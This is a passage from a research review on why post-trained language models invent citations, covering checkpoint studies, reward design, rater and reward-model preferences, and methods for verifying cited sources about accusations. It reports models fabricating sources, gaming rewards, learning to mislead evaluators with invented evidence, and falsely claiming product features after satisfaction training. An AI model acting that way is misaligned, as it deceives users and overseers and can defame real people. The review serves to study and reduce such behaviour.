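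This control doesn't separate the effect of asking for citations from the effect of requiring at least two. If each citation independently has a 40% chance of being invented, an answer with two citations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of containing at least one invention. In a later analysis of 15 checkpoints, the request multiplied the odds of an invented source 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. With the number of citations held constant, that figure dropped to 2.28, so much of the effect comes from citing more. Asking for "a source" instead would help separate the effect of the request from that of the quota.

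The 15 checkpoints included three additions: a chat version of Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-72B. The Qwen base model broke the pattern. Here are the unadjusted shares of answers with an invented source for all four base models:

| Base model | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
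| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi does not know why Qwen behaved like a post-trained model. Perhaps its pretraining text already included many questions with model answers, in which case "base" would mean something different for each developer. The main result held after the addition. The post-trained share rose from 35.2% to 74.9%, and the gap between post-trained and base models was 41.5 points. But we can't conclude that asking for citations generally makes base models invent fewer of them.

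### Where the rise happens

The copies from the middle of training show when the models began to invent more. This table averages the unadjusted figures in Naboulsi's tables across the three original families and all four prompts.

| Checkpoint | Answers with any citation | Answers with an invented source | Share of citing answers with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 7% | 48% |
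| After fine-tuning | 61% | 33% | 54% |
| After preference training | 80% | 47% | 59% |
| Final release | 80% | 47% | 59% |

Fine-tuning on example answers added about 25 points to the rate of invented sources, preference training added 14, and the last stage added less than one. Naboulsi correctly concludes that most of the rise has happened by the end of fine-tuning, but preference training still accounts for about a third of it.

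Among answers that cited sources, the share with an invented one changed much less. In Tülu 3 70B, it was about 48% at both the start and the end. The base models' citations were already unreliable but rare, and post-training mainly made the models cite more often. Answers that cited sources also averaged more citations, about 1.7 in the final releases compared with 1.3 in the base models. This alone would make an answer more likely to include at least one invented source.

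These results weaken the claim that raters are the main cause. Fine-tuning happens before raters compare the model's answers, and it involves no score for the model to exploit. If the example answers are usually complete and name their sources, the model can learn to cite sources without gaining the knowledge that made the examples correct.

Raters may still have had an indirect influence, because developers often use existing models to write example answers, and raters' preferences may have shaped those models. Naboulsi also found that a simple judge that saw only surface features would prefer the post-trained answers because they cite more. This shows that raters could have rewarded citations, but not that they did. The flat last stage is also weak evidence about reward models. In Tülu 3, that stage rewards answers that pass automatic checks, such as whether a maths solution is right, so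 a preference for citations had little chance to affect it.

### A prediction that failed

Naboulsi's main prediction about training was that if it had rewarded invention, the rise would be steepest for real but obscure works. A model is unlikely to remember such works and can't remember ones that don't exist, so if recall were the whole problem, it should treat questions about both alike.

The estimated share of answers with an invented source rose about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure ones, where it went from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final releases. With each stage, the odds of an invented source grew 1.09 times as much for obscure works as for well-known ones. The 95% interval, 0.98 to 1.21, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

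The study was designed for 23 checkpoints. With only 12, it had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, below its 80% target. Naboulsi therefore added the three extra checkpoints, after seeing the first result but under a rule that fixed in advance which ones to add and when to stop. This raised the chance to 83%. The new estimate was 0.93, in the opposite direction from the prediction, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01.

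How much this counts against reward hacking depends on the reward. A scorer that never looks up sources gives an invented citation the same credit whatever the question is about, so it could easily produce an even rise. Imitation of example answers could also produce one. The failed prediction rules out the more specific idea that these models learned to invent sources mainly where real ones are hard to recall.

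### Recall and permission to abstain

Recall affects how often models invent sources. The next table shows the unadjusted rates for each kind of work, combined across the 12 checkpoints.

| Work requested | Question alone | Two citations requested | Long answer requested | Uncertainty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| Real but obscure | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
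| Nonexistent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

Models given only the question invented sources most often when there was nothing to recall. But asking for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where it raised the rate of invented sources by almost 29 points. A model may remember the famous work but still need a second citation to reach the minimum of two. This would be consistent with the padding that quotas cause in other tasks.

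Giving the models permission to be uncertain reduced invented sources for every kind of work. It also cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. Among answers that still cited something, the share with an invented source fell from about 49% to 35%, so the models dropped invented sources more readily than real ones.

This is evidence that a model can avoid inventing a source even when it has nothing to recall. When the prompt allowed the same checkpoints to omit citations, they left out many that they would otherwise have invented. But the effect varied considerably between models, and even then, about one in seven answers about nonexistent works contained an invented source.

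### What a probe can detect

Naboulsi also used a probe to look for signs of invention inside the final version of Tülu 3 8B. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, in this case to predict whether a citation is real or invented. Its AUROC is the probability that it scores a random invented citation as more likely to be invented than a random real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

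The plan was to test whether a probe for general truthfulness would also work on citations. After training on about 4,000 true and false statements, the probe scored 0.947 on other statements of that kind. On 4,587 citations from the model's own answers, it scored 0.434, within the range for probes with randomly shuffled labels.

A second probe, trained on citations, scored 0.886 on citations from other questions. Naboulsi checked whether this probe was only detecting hard questions. A probe that estimated difficulty scored just 0.522 at telling real citations from invented ones, so difficulty, at least as measured here, does not explain the result.

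The model's activity therefore contains information about whether a citation is real, and developers might use it to decide which citations to check first. The result does not show that the model knows a citation is fake, because the probe may be detecting the difference between reproducing a memorised title and assembling a new one, which would fit the recall explanation as well as the reward explanation. Naboulsi also did not test whether changing the signal would change the answer. The experiment used a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the planned 70-billion-parameter one because of a lack of computing power.

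### From court cases to accusations

The study's 900 questions cover court opinions and academic works, not accusations. Databases list court opinions and academic works, while many accusations would rest on local news, which is harder to check. Developers may also train models to refuse questions about people's misconduct. The models tested had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and none were closed commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers do not publish the checkpoints needed for a before-and-after comparison.

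Instruction-following is a serious alternative explanation to reward hacking. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask. A model that complies with "give at least two citations" but has no way to look any up will invent some, even if no scorer ever preferred invented sources. The control for length does not test this. Compliance would also explain why permission to be uncertain worked. It less obviously explains why the rate rose from 9.0% to 34.2% when the prompt was the question alone, but those questions ask for particular works, so they are partly requests for citations.

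Researchers could measure what post-training adds to clustering by asking the same series of checkpoints matched questions about thefts, transfers and awards. Suppose a base model cites invented sources in 10% of both its accusations and its neutral claims, and the final model does so in 55% of accusations and 40% of neutral claims. Post-training would have added 15 points of clustering, the gap between the final model's two rates. If both rates instead rose to 40%, it would have added none, although people would still see many more accusations with invented sources.

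### Changing the reward

Naboulsi compared checkpoints that other developers had already trained, and so could not show which part of the training caused the rise. To test the reward, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. They could take one fine-tuned checkpoint and train three copies of it on the same prompts:

- The first copy earns extra credit for every citation, and nobody checks the sources.
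- The second earns the credit only if a verifier confirms that the source exists and supports the claim.
- The third earns no credit for citing.

If unchecked credit causes invention, the first copy should invent more sources than the third. A difference on questions that do not ask for sources would be especially strong evidence, because following instructions could not easily explain it. Each reward needs several training runs, since two runs with the same reward can differ by chance. Researchers should also record how much information each answer gives, because *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models can learn to avoid errors by giving less.

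*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind on short factual answers, comparing two rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B. The right-or-wrong reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstention. The three-way reward differed only in giving 0 for abstention. The training method compares several answers to the same question. When one answer is wrong and another abstains, the right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, while the three-way reward gives the abstention a higher one. Under the three-way reward, a guess with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the score for abstaining only if p is above one half.

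These are the average results on four sets of questions, without search:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing only the reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by about two thirds and lowered accuracy by less than 6 points. This is strong evidence that the reward can cause guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Fine-tuning on correct answers involves no reward, yet it did even more damage than the right-or-wrong reward, which is consistent with the large rise Naboulsi found after fine-tuning.

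Other experiments support a causal role for the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for abstaining and found that this directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. In *KARL* (2026), a fixed three-way reward could push a model into abstaining too much early in training, before it had learned to find correct answers. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which tested longer answers, a reward based on checking them against retrieved documents reduced factual errors more than fine-tuning or preference training did.

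For citations, the closest experiment is in *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes a model that searches for material and writes research reports. Training continued twice from a checkpoint in the middle of reinforcement learning, once with a reward for citations and once without, with everything else identical. The average score for report quality was 60.6 with the citation reward and 61.2 without it, but this score can't show whether the reward changed the number of invented sources. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trains a pair of models to write and answer peer reviews, and does penalise references that the models' searches did not find. Performance on this part of the reward improved slowly through most of training, while the models learned the required format within 100 steps. There was no matching run without the penalty, so the improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone.

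Changing the reward would test only the later stages of post-training. The largest rise came during fine-tuning, so researchers should also vary the example answers. They could fine-tune three copies of one base model on the same questions. The first copy would learn from answers with their citations left in, the second from answers with the citations removed, and the third from answers with "I have no source for this" in place of any citation to a work the base model can't recall. If the first copy invents far more sources than the others, developers could prevent much of the problem during fine-tuning, before any rater sees an answer.

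## Measuring how raters and reward models respond to citations

Preference training accounted for about a third of the rise in invented sources that Naboulsi measured. Raters could have caused this part of the rise if they preferred answers with citations and seldom checked them. Researchers have tested both conditions on people and on models, though mostly with topics far removed from accusations.

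### From choices to a score

To turn raters' choices between two answers into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference between the scores is the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

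Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one has a citation, and a citation adds 0.6 to the log-odds that raters prefer an answer. Raters then prefer the answer with the citation in 1 / (1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%, of comparisons. If they don't look up the source, an invented citation adds the same 0.6 as a real one.

Occasional checking reduces this advantage but doesn't reverse it. If raters check a share c of the citations and always reject an answer when they discover an invented source, an answer with an invented source wins (1 − c) × 0.646 of its comparisons. With 10% of citations checked, it still wins 58%. Raters would have to check about 23% to bring its win rate down to 50%.

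Reinforcement learning can turn a modest preference into a large change in behaviour. When the reward comes from people's judgments, engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, with a strength β. If training reached its theoretical optimum and the answers were otherwise equal, the odds of an answer containing a citation would become:

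new odds = old odds × e^(advantage / β)

With an advantage of 0.6 and a β of 0.2, the odds grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. A model that cited sources in 10% of its answers would then cite them in 69%. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the calculation is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. The same reasoning should apply to invented sources. A reward for citing can favour real articles about a person if the model can reproduce citations to several of them, but it rewards invention if the model can reproduce none, because every answer with a citation then contains an invented one.

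### What people prefer

To make raters' work easier, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) searched the web and showed raters passages from the pages they found, so raters could compare each answer with its evidence. The passages came from real pages, so the models had little opportunity to invent them, but OpenAI's researchers warned that selective quotation could still mislead raters. A chatbot without search gives raters much less evidence, often only a headline and a date.

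*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of votes on cited answers. Over seven weeks, visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed search systems and could vote for the better one. The researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models and used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how features of the answers affected the votes. Answers with more citations tended to get more votes (coefficient 0.209), as did longer answers (0.334).

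For about 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Supporting and irrelevant citations had similar coefficients, 0.29 and 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The coefficients refer to differences on a normalised scale, so they don't measure the effect of one additional citation. For both supporting and irrelevant citations, a one-unit advantage on that scale corresponds to winning about 57% of otherwise even comparisons.

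Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Systems that read more web pages also cite more, and users may like their answers for reasons other than the citations. Reasoning models tended to cite fewer sources than similar models without reasoning, yet did better in the votes, so citation counts alone don't decide the votes. The irrelevant citations were real pages, so this evidence concerns unsupported citations and applies only indirectly to invented sources.

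Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested invalid references in a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. They randomly assigned participants to see AI-generated search answers with or without reference links, on nine topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. Some of the linked answers had valid references, and others had invented, broken or otherwise invalid ones. The links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the references were valid.

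Another part of the experiment used colours to show the system's confidence in each passage. The colours lowered trust even when they indicated high confidence. If raters react the same way, they will prefer an answer that simply cites something to one that accurately states its uncertainty, which would discourage models from abstaining.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people checked the citations in GPT-4's answers. The 303 participants each asked ten questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to relevant pages, and others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

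Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was small enough to be chance, so the first citation may matter most. After adjusting for demographics, the researchers estimated that having citations added 0.39 points and that random links took away 0.27, so random citations had a net gain of about 0.13. They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the net gain could easily be zero.

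Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. Even this overstates how carefully they checked, because a check meant holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. An invented address on a real newspaper's website would pass that check. People who checked trusted the answer less, but we can't tell whether checking caused their distrust or resulted from it. Those who checked a random link did not trust the chatbot any less afterwards.

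The two experiments seem to conflict on whether bad citations make people view an answer less favorably. One likely reason is that a link taken from someone else's question looks wrong at a glance, whereas an invented reference usually matches the topic. If so, Li and Aral's result better predicts how people respond to invented sources. Neither experiment had people choose between two answers, as raters do, and the participants were ordinary users, not paid raters with instructions. Trained raters may check citations more often, but they would have to check much more than 9.8% of the time to remove the advantage in the example above.

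### Models as raters

Raters can also be language models. When a model favours an answer because of the authorities the answer mentions, researchers call this authority bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes testing for it by adding book citations, website references or quotations from famous people to an answer and seeing whether the judgment changes.

Results conflict on whether model judges favor answers with citations. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) cites earlier research in which judges treated references as a sign of quality even when they were irrelevant or useless. It then reports two attempts to fool GPT-4o-mini, one by adding genuine references on the general subject of the question and the other by imitating a GPT-4 answer with formal citations throughout. Neither trick worked, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary and lowered the score. However, a judge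 would be less likely to call a citation unnecessary if it appeared to be the only evidence for an accusation.

Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, measured how citations affect what models write. Their benchmark, published in June, combines true and false claims with real and invented citations in general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They gave the prompts to seven models and had another model mark the responses that contained errors.

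Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised the error rate in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it in six of them. When the claim was false, an invented citation reduced errors in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, possibly because it counted against the claim. It slightly increased errors in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and hardly changed them in DeepSeek V3.2. The prestige of the journal or other outlet had little effect, and legal claims were the least affected.

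Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, tested three older models on false claims only and found a much more uniform effect. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose from 24% without a citation to 64% with a randomly chosen invented citation and 61% with one that suited the topic. The newer models may be more sceptical, but the difference could also come from the two benchmarks' different prompts and graders.

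Both benchmarks test how a model responds to a citation in its prompt. A model that accepts a false claim because of an invented source would probably also be a poor judge of answers that cite invented sources, but the models in these studies didn't have to choose between answers.

Mao and colleagues found that their own grader, GPT-4.1 without web access, had passed an answer with an invented citation. A small model had written that, according to The Wall Street Journal, a basketball team plays only in California. The newspaper had run no such article. The grader passed the answer because it judged the claim correct, and the researchers had told it to go by the claim whenever it couldn't confirm the citation. This rule is reasonable for well-known facts, but a grader that has no information about a small-town school principal can't judge a claim about them either, so it can only go by whether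 the claim appears to be supported.

### A scorer that sees only the surface

Naboulsi built a deliberately naive scorer to find out what such a grader might reward. Its inputs were four features of an answer: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and the journal or other venue names looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed.

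Naboulsi trained the scorer on 14,400 answers from the Tülu 3 models, half of them from post-trained checkpoints, and tested it on 3,600 pairs of answers from a different model family, OLMo 2. Each pair had one answer from the base model and one from the final release. The scorer chose the post-trained answer in 86% of pairs. A small language model given the whole text did slightly better, at 87%.

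To find out how much of this preference came from the number of citations, Naboulsi first limited the test to pairs whose counts differed by no more than one. The preference fell to 79%, but the base model cited so rarely that many of these pairs still compared an answer with no citation to an answer with one. In a later, unplanned test, Naboulsi kept only pairs with equal counts, and the preference nearly vanished, at 51.6%.

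Naboulsi concludes that the scorer rewarded the number of citations and that plausible-looking details added almost nothing. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because 856 of the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations were ties. Only about 5% of the base model's answers contained any citation, and about a quarter of the post-trained model's answers had none, so in most of the ties there were probably no citations in either answer, and therefore no author names or formatting to compare. The scorer chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48 pairs, but 48 pairs are too few to settle whether a convincing citation scores higher than a clumsy one.

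The training set also contained no votes by human raters, so we don't know whether the reward models behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 shared this preference.

### Training for approval

The studies so far show what raters reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on such rewards, then measured whether people became easier to fool.

In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other to general votes from a public chatbot comparison site. In the other task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if the program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the quick checks people made. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes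 to judge each program, without knowing whether the model had produced it before or after training.

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved. The last two columns show how often evaluators approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
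|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models made up evidence both before and after this training. The evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, and evaluators found it more convincing afterwards. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics in quotation marks, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. So preference training might make invented sources harder to spot even if it does not make them more common, and a study that only counts them would not detect this.

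In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems they found when trying to replicate the passage results. The training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model did not see the passages at all. The trained model ended up giving the same option about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could increase its reward only by arguing better.

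They then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The improvement therefore came largely from the full passages, though the change of model or method also mattered.

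Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, roughly a third of the prompts were also missing text, but they did not retrain the model for that task. They accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study greatly overstates the effect in ordinary training. Wen's team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't read everything either.

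This dispute matters less for invented sources than for answers to questions about a passage. A chatbot that is asked about an obscure person and cannot search a newspaper archive is in much the same position as the model with the shortened passage. A rater who never opens the archive is like the reward model that never saw the story. So the flawed experiment may represent this problem fairly well. The corrected experiment suggests that giving both the model and the scorer the text they need would help.

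Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report a related result from a simulated shop. An assistant based on Llama 3 8B had to tell customers whether the cheapest product had a feature they wanted. When it had no information about the feature, it claimed the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training for customer satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards, while expressions of uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. Even when its instructions stated that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

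The model's internal probabilities still distinguished true from false claims about as well as before, so the training seems to have changed what the model reported more than the information it had. This is not a replication of Wen's study. The training rewarded a customer's immediate satisfaction, which favours good news, and an accusation is rarely good news. But the model expressed uncertainty less often, as we would expect if raters preferred an answer that looked supported to an honest "I don't know".

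### Would raters treat accusations differently?

None of these studies asked raters to compare accusations with harmless claims. The closest evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, whose participants trusted answers to political questions 0.31 points more than answers to other questions. The researchers suspect this is because people phrased the questions to fit what they already believed. A rater who already dislikes a politician might likewise accept an accusation without opening the source.

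Raters might also be stricter about accusations. They could demand a source for every accusation, which would reward models for inventing one, or they could mark down all accusations, sourced or not, which would teach models to avoid making accusations. Developers' instructions to raters may encourage either approach.

The table uses made-up scores to compare these possibilities. The answer "I know of no wrongdoing" scores 0. The raters do not check sources, so a source can be real or invented.

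| How raters treat accusations | Score without a source | Score with a source | Source beats no source | Accusation with a source beats "none known" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like harmless claims | 0 | 0.6 | 65% | 65% |
| They demand a source | −0.9 | 0.6 | 82% | 65% |
| They mark down every accusation | −2 | −1.4 | 65% | 20% |
| Both | −2.9 | −1.4 | 82% | 20% |

In the last row, raters prefer the answer that accuses nobody in 80% of comparisons, so training on their choices would make accusations rarer. But when an answer does accuse someone, raters prefer the version with a source in 82% of comparisons, compared with 65% for a harmless claim. The model could then invent fewer sources per question about wrongdoing but more per accusation. A developer who measured only how often the model accuses people would see an improvement and might miss the increase in invented sources per accusation.

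### An experiment with a fictional newspaper

To find out which row is closest to the truth, researchers need pairs of answers that differ only in the source. To avoid accusing real people, they could write several hundred short articles about fictional residents for the archive of a made-up newspaper, the *Eastmere Courier*, and tell raters that the archive is complete. A source then counts as real if it is in the archive and invented otherwise.

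Each claim is either an accusation, such as a theft by a school principal, or a harmless event, such as a transfer. For each claim, the researchers write one answer that cites a real article, one that cites an invented article and one without a source. The wording is otherwise identical, except for a neutral sentence added to the answer without a source to match the length of the others. They also write a fourth answer along the lines of "I know of no such event." They need this answer to detect raters who mark down every accusation.

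The claims in this first set must be true according to the archive, since otherwise no real article could support them. A second set, made up of false claims, needs only the versions with an invented source, no source and the denial. This set would show whether raters reward a false accusation for looking well sourced.

Half of the raters have one minute per pair and can't open the archive, while the other half have ten minutes and can search it. Everyone receives the same instruction, to choose the better answer. It doesn't mention sources, because a reminder to check them would change the behaviour being measured. The software should record which articles the raters open, because those with time to check may not do so.

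The main comparison is between accusations and harmless claims, measured by how often an answer with an invented source beats the same answer without one. To distinguish a rate of 65% from one of 75% with the usual 80% power, researchers need about 325 judgments for each kind of claim. Testing both real and invented sources, with and without time to check, takes eight groups and about 2,600 judgments. The comparisons with the denial and the set of false claims would add more. Having 260 raters judge ten pairs each is better than having 26 raters judge a hundred each.

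If an invented source raises hurried raters' scores more for accusations than for harmless claims, preference training could cause invented sources to cluster around accusations. If it raises both equally, raters may still increase the number of invented sources, but their ratings don't explain why accusations would have more. If the advantage disappears when raters have time, working conditions are more to blame than what raters value.

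Researchers should also have reward models score the same pairs. The difference between the scores with and without the invented source is the extra reward that training would give for including it. Scoring takes little computation, so researchers can test thousands of pairs, varying the names, crimes and newspapers to check that the difference does not depend on one example.

Giving human raters more time may not be enough to fix the reward model. Suppose careful raters let a real source add 0.6 to an answer's score and an invented one subtract 2, and half of the sources are invented. Answers with a source would then win 38% of comparisons with answers that have none. A reward model that can't distinguish real sources from invented ones by the text would learn to subtract about 0.5 for any citation. A language model trained with it would learn to leave out sources, including the ones readers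 need to check an accusation. To reward real sources, the reward model also needs access to the archive.

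## Checking whether a cited source exists and supports the accusation

Every measured rate of invented sources depends on a verifier, a person or program that checks whether a cited source exists and supports the claim. Verifiers sometimes mistake real sources for invented ones, and this error may be more common for accusations than for harmless claims.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose a model writes that the Eastmere school board suspended Dana Holloway in January 2019 and that a court later convicted Holloway of theft. The model cites an *Eastmere Courier* article from 4 March 2019. These are two claims, and the article might support only one. The first step is to list each claim separately with the source the model gave for it, and to copy the headline, date, quotation and link exactly.

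*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI answers about the news, keeps a claim only if it makes sense by itself, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and means the same as the original answer. "A court convicted the principal" fails the first test because it doesn't name the principal. Someone should also read a sample of whole answers, because a program that splits answers into claims may drop an accusation, and no later check would reveal the omission.

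Copying errors can distort a citation check. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects a January paper that reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of AI research led nowhere. The original program read the references from PDF files. Some identifiers failed because missing spaces had joined them to the words that followed, and the program mistook pieces of tables for references. It found no citations in 16 of the surveys.

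İlter read the references from the papers' source files, reviewed the doubtful ones by hand, and found that 13 of 9,012 (0.14%) were invented. None of the 939 citations flagged in January was among the 13. The equivalent precaution for chatbot answers is to save the raw text and links instead of working from a screenshot or printout.

### Looking for the source

For a newspaper article, the checker starts with the newspaper's own archive. The search should cover the person's name around the cited date as well as the headline, because newspapers often change headlines between print and web. If the archive is incomplete, a library's news database or the newspaper's staff may be able to help find the article. For a quotation, the checker searches for a distinctive phrase from it.

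Court documents can be hard to find, even though they are public records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the US federal courts' own system charges by the page and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit, has gaps. The researchers' test set included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0% because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding.

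An invented reference can also partly match a real source. Nine of İlter's 13 invented references had a real paper's subject but the wrong authors and an altered title or venue. Two of the nine had the real paper's correct identifier, so a program that only looked up identifiers would have accepted them. An invented news story could likewise include a real reporter's name and a working link, so a check has to confirm that the headline, date, author and link all belong to the same article.

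A checker should record a source as nonexistent only after failing to find it in an archive known to be complete for the cited date, or after the outlet confirms that it never ran the article. Finding nothing in an incomplete archive is weaker evidence.

### Dead links

A link can fail because the newspaper redesigned its website, removed the article or put it behind a paywall, or because the server blocks automated visitors. In one of Rao and colleagues' two datasets, servers refused access to between 6.6% and 17.0% of all links, depending on the model. When Rao and colleagues opened such pages in a real browser, 99.7% were live. A program that counted them as dead would have greatly overestimated the number of invented links.

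Their free tool, urlhealth, sorts links into four groups: live, dead but archived, likely invented, and unknown. "Likely invented" means dead and absent from the Wayback Machine. That test is reasonable for screening thousands of links, but the Wayback Machine lacks many real pages, probably including a small-town newspaper's old crime stories. When a "likely invented" link is cited for an accusation, a person should look for the story in the newspaper's own archive.

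A checker can also mistake an invented source for a real one. Some websites send visitors to the home page when an address doesn't exist, so the link seems to work. The checker therefore has to see the article itself.

### The right person and the right claim

An article about a Dana Holloway who stole money may be about someone else with the same name. The checker should look for at least two matching details besides the name, such as an employer, a town, an age or a middle name, and make sure that no detail conflicts with what is known about the person. A photograph helps only if it comes from the article. If the name is common and there are no other details, the checker should record the result as "could not be checked".

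Next, the checker finds the sentence that supports the claim and copies it into the record. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports an audit that distinguished between pages that state a claim literally and those that only imply it. Accusations should require literal support. For example, an article may report missing school funds and, two paragraphs later, the principal's resignation, without stating that the principal took the money.

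The checker then records how serious the accusation is and how far the case had gone: an allegation, a police investigation, a charge or a verdict. If the model reports a conviction but the article reports only a charge, the article doesn't support the claim, even though it exists and concerns the right person. The checker should also look for the outcome of the case, even when the cited article is accurate, because a charge from March may have ended in an acquittal in September.

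A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Source | Exists; does not exist; could not be checked |
| Person | Same person; someone else; could not be checked |
| Support | States the claim; only implies it; does not support it; contradicts it; could not be checked |
| Stage in the answer, and stage in the source | Allegation; investigation; charge; conviction; acquittal or dropped case |
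| Seriousness | Violent or sexual crime; other crime; professional misconduct |
| Evidence | Archives searched, search terms, date of the search, supporting sentence |

An answer that denies an accusation needs separate treatment, because a missing source is not a fault there. If the model writes that no court has convicted Holloway, for example, there may be no article to cite.

### When nobody can tell

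"Could not be checked" should remain a separate category, because counting these sources as invented would penalise models for citing closed newspapers and paywalled articles, while counting them as real would let models avoid a penalty by citing things that nobody can look up. In *NewsBench*, experts mark a claim as false only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and as true if the evidence is ambiguous. That rule would be dangerous for accusations, since an unsupported rumour about a private person would often be marked as true.

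Accusations are probably harder to check than harmless claims. Courts seal some criminal records, so a search can find nothing even when the case exists. Some newspapers remove old crime stories at the request of the people in them, who would have little reason to request the removal of a harmless story, such as one about a teaching award.

Here is what that could do to a comparison, with made-up numbers:

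| | Accusations | Harmless claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sources cited | 200 | 200 |
| Exist | 110 | 140 |
| Do not exist | 60 | 54 |
| Could not be checked | 30 | 6 |
| Invented, if every unchecked source exists | 30% | 27% |
| Invented, if no unchecked source exists | 45% | 30% |

A program that counts a source as invented whenever a search fails to find it would report a gap of 15 points. The evidence is consistent with any gap from 0 to 18 points, and the only way to narrow that range is to check more of the 36 unresolved sources.

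If a program stops before it finishes checking a citation, that citation has not passed and also belongs with the unchecked ones. Liu and colleagues gave their checking agent 30 steps for each excerpt. In over a third of the errors it missed, of the kinds they reviewed, the agent had run out of steps before it finished checking the citation.

### How accurate the tools are

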